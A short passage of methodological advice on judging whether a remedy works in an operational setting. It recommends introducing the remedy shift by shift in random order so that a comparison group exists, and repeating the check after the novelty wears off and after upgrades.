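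The staff, the workload or the system itself may change at the same time as the remedy is introduced. Introducing the remedy on some shifts before others, in random order, provides a comparison group with little extra work. The check needs repeating some months later, when the novelty has worn off, and after any upgrade, because operators may still treat the new version like the old one.
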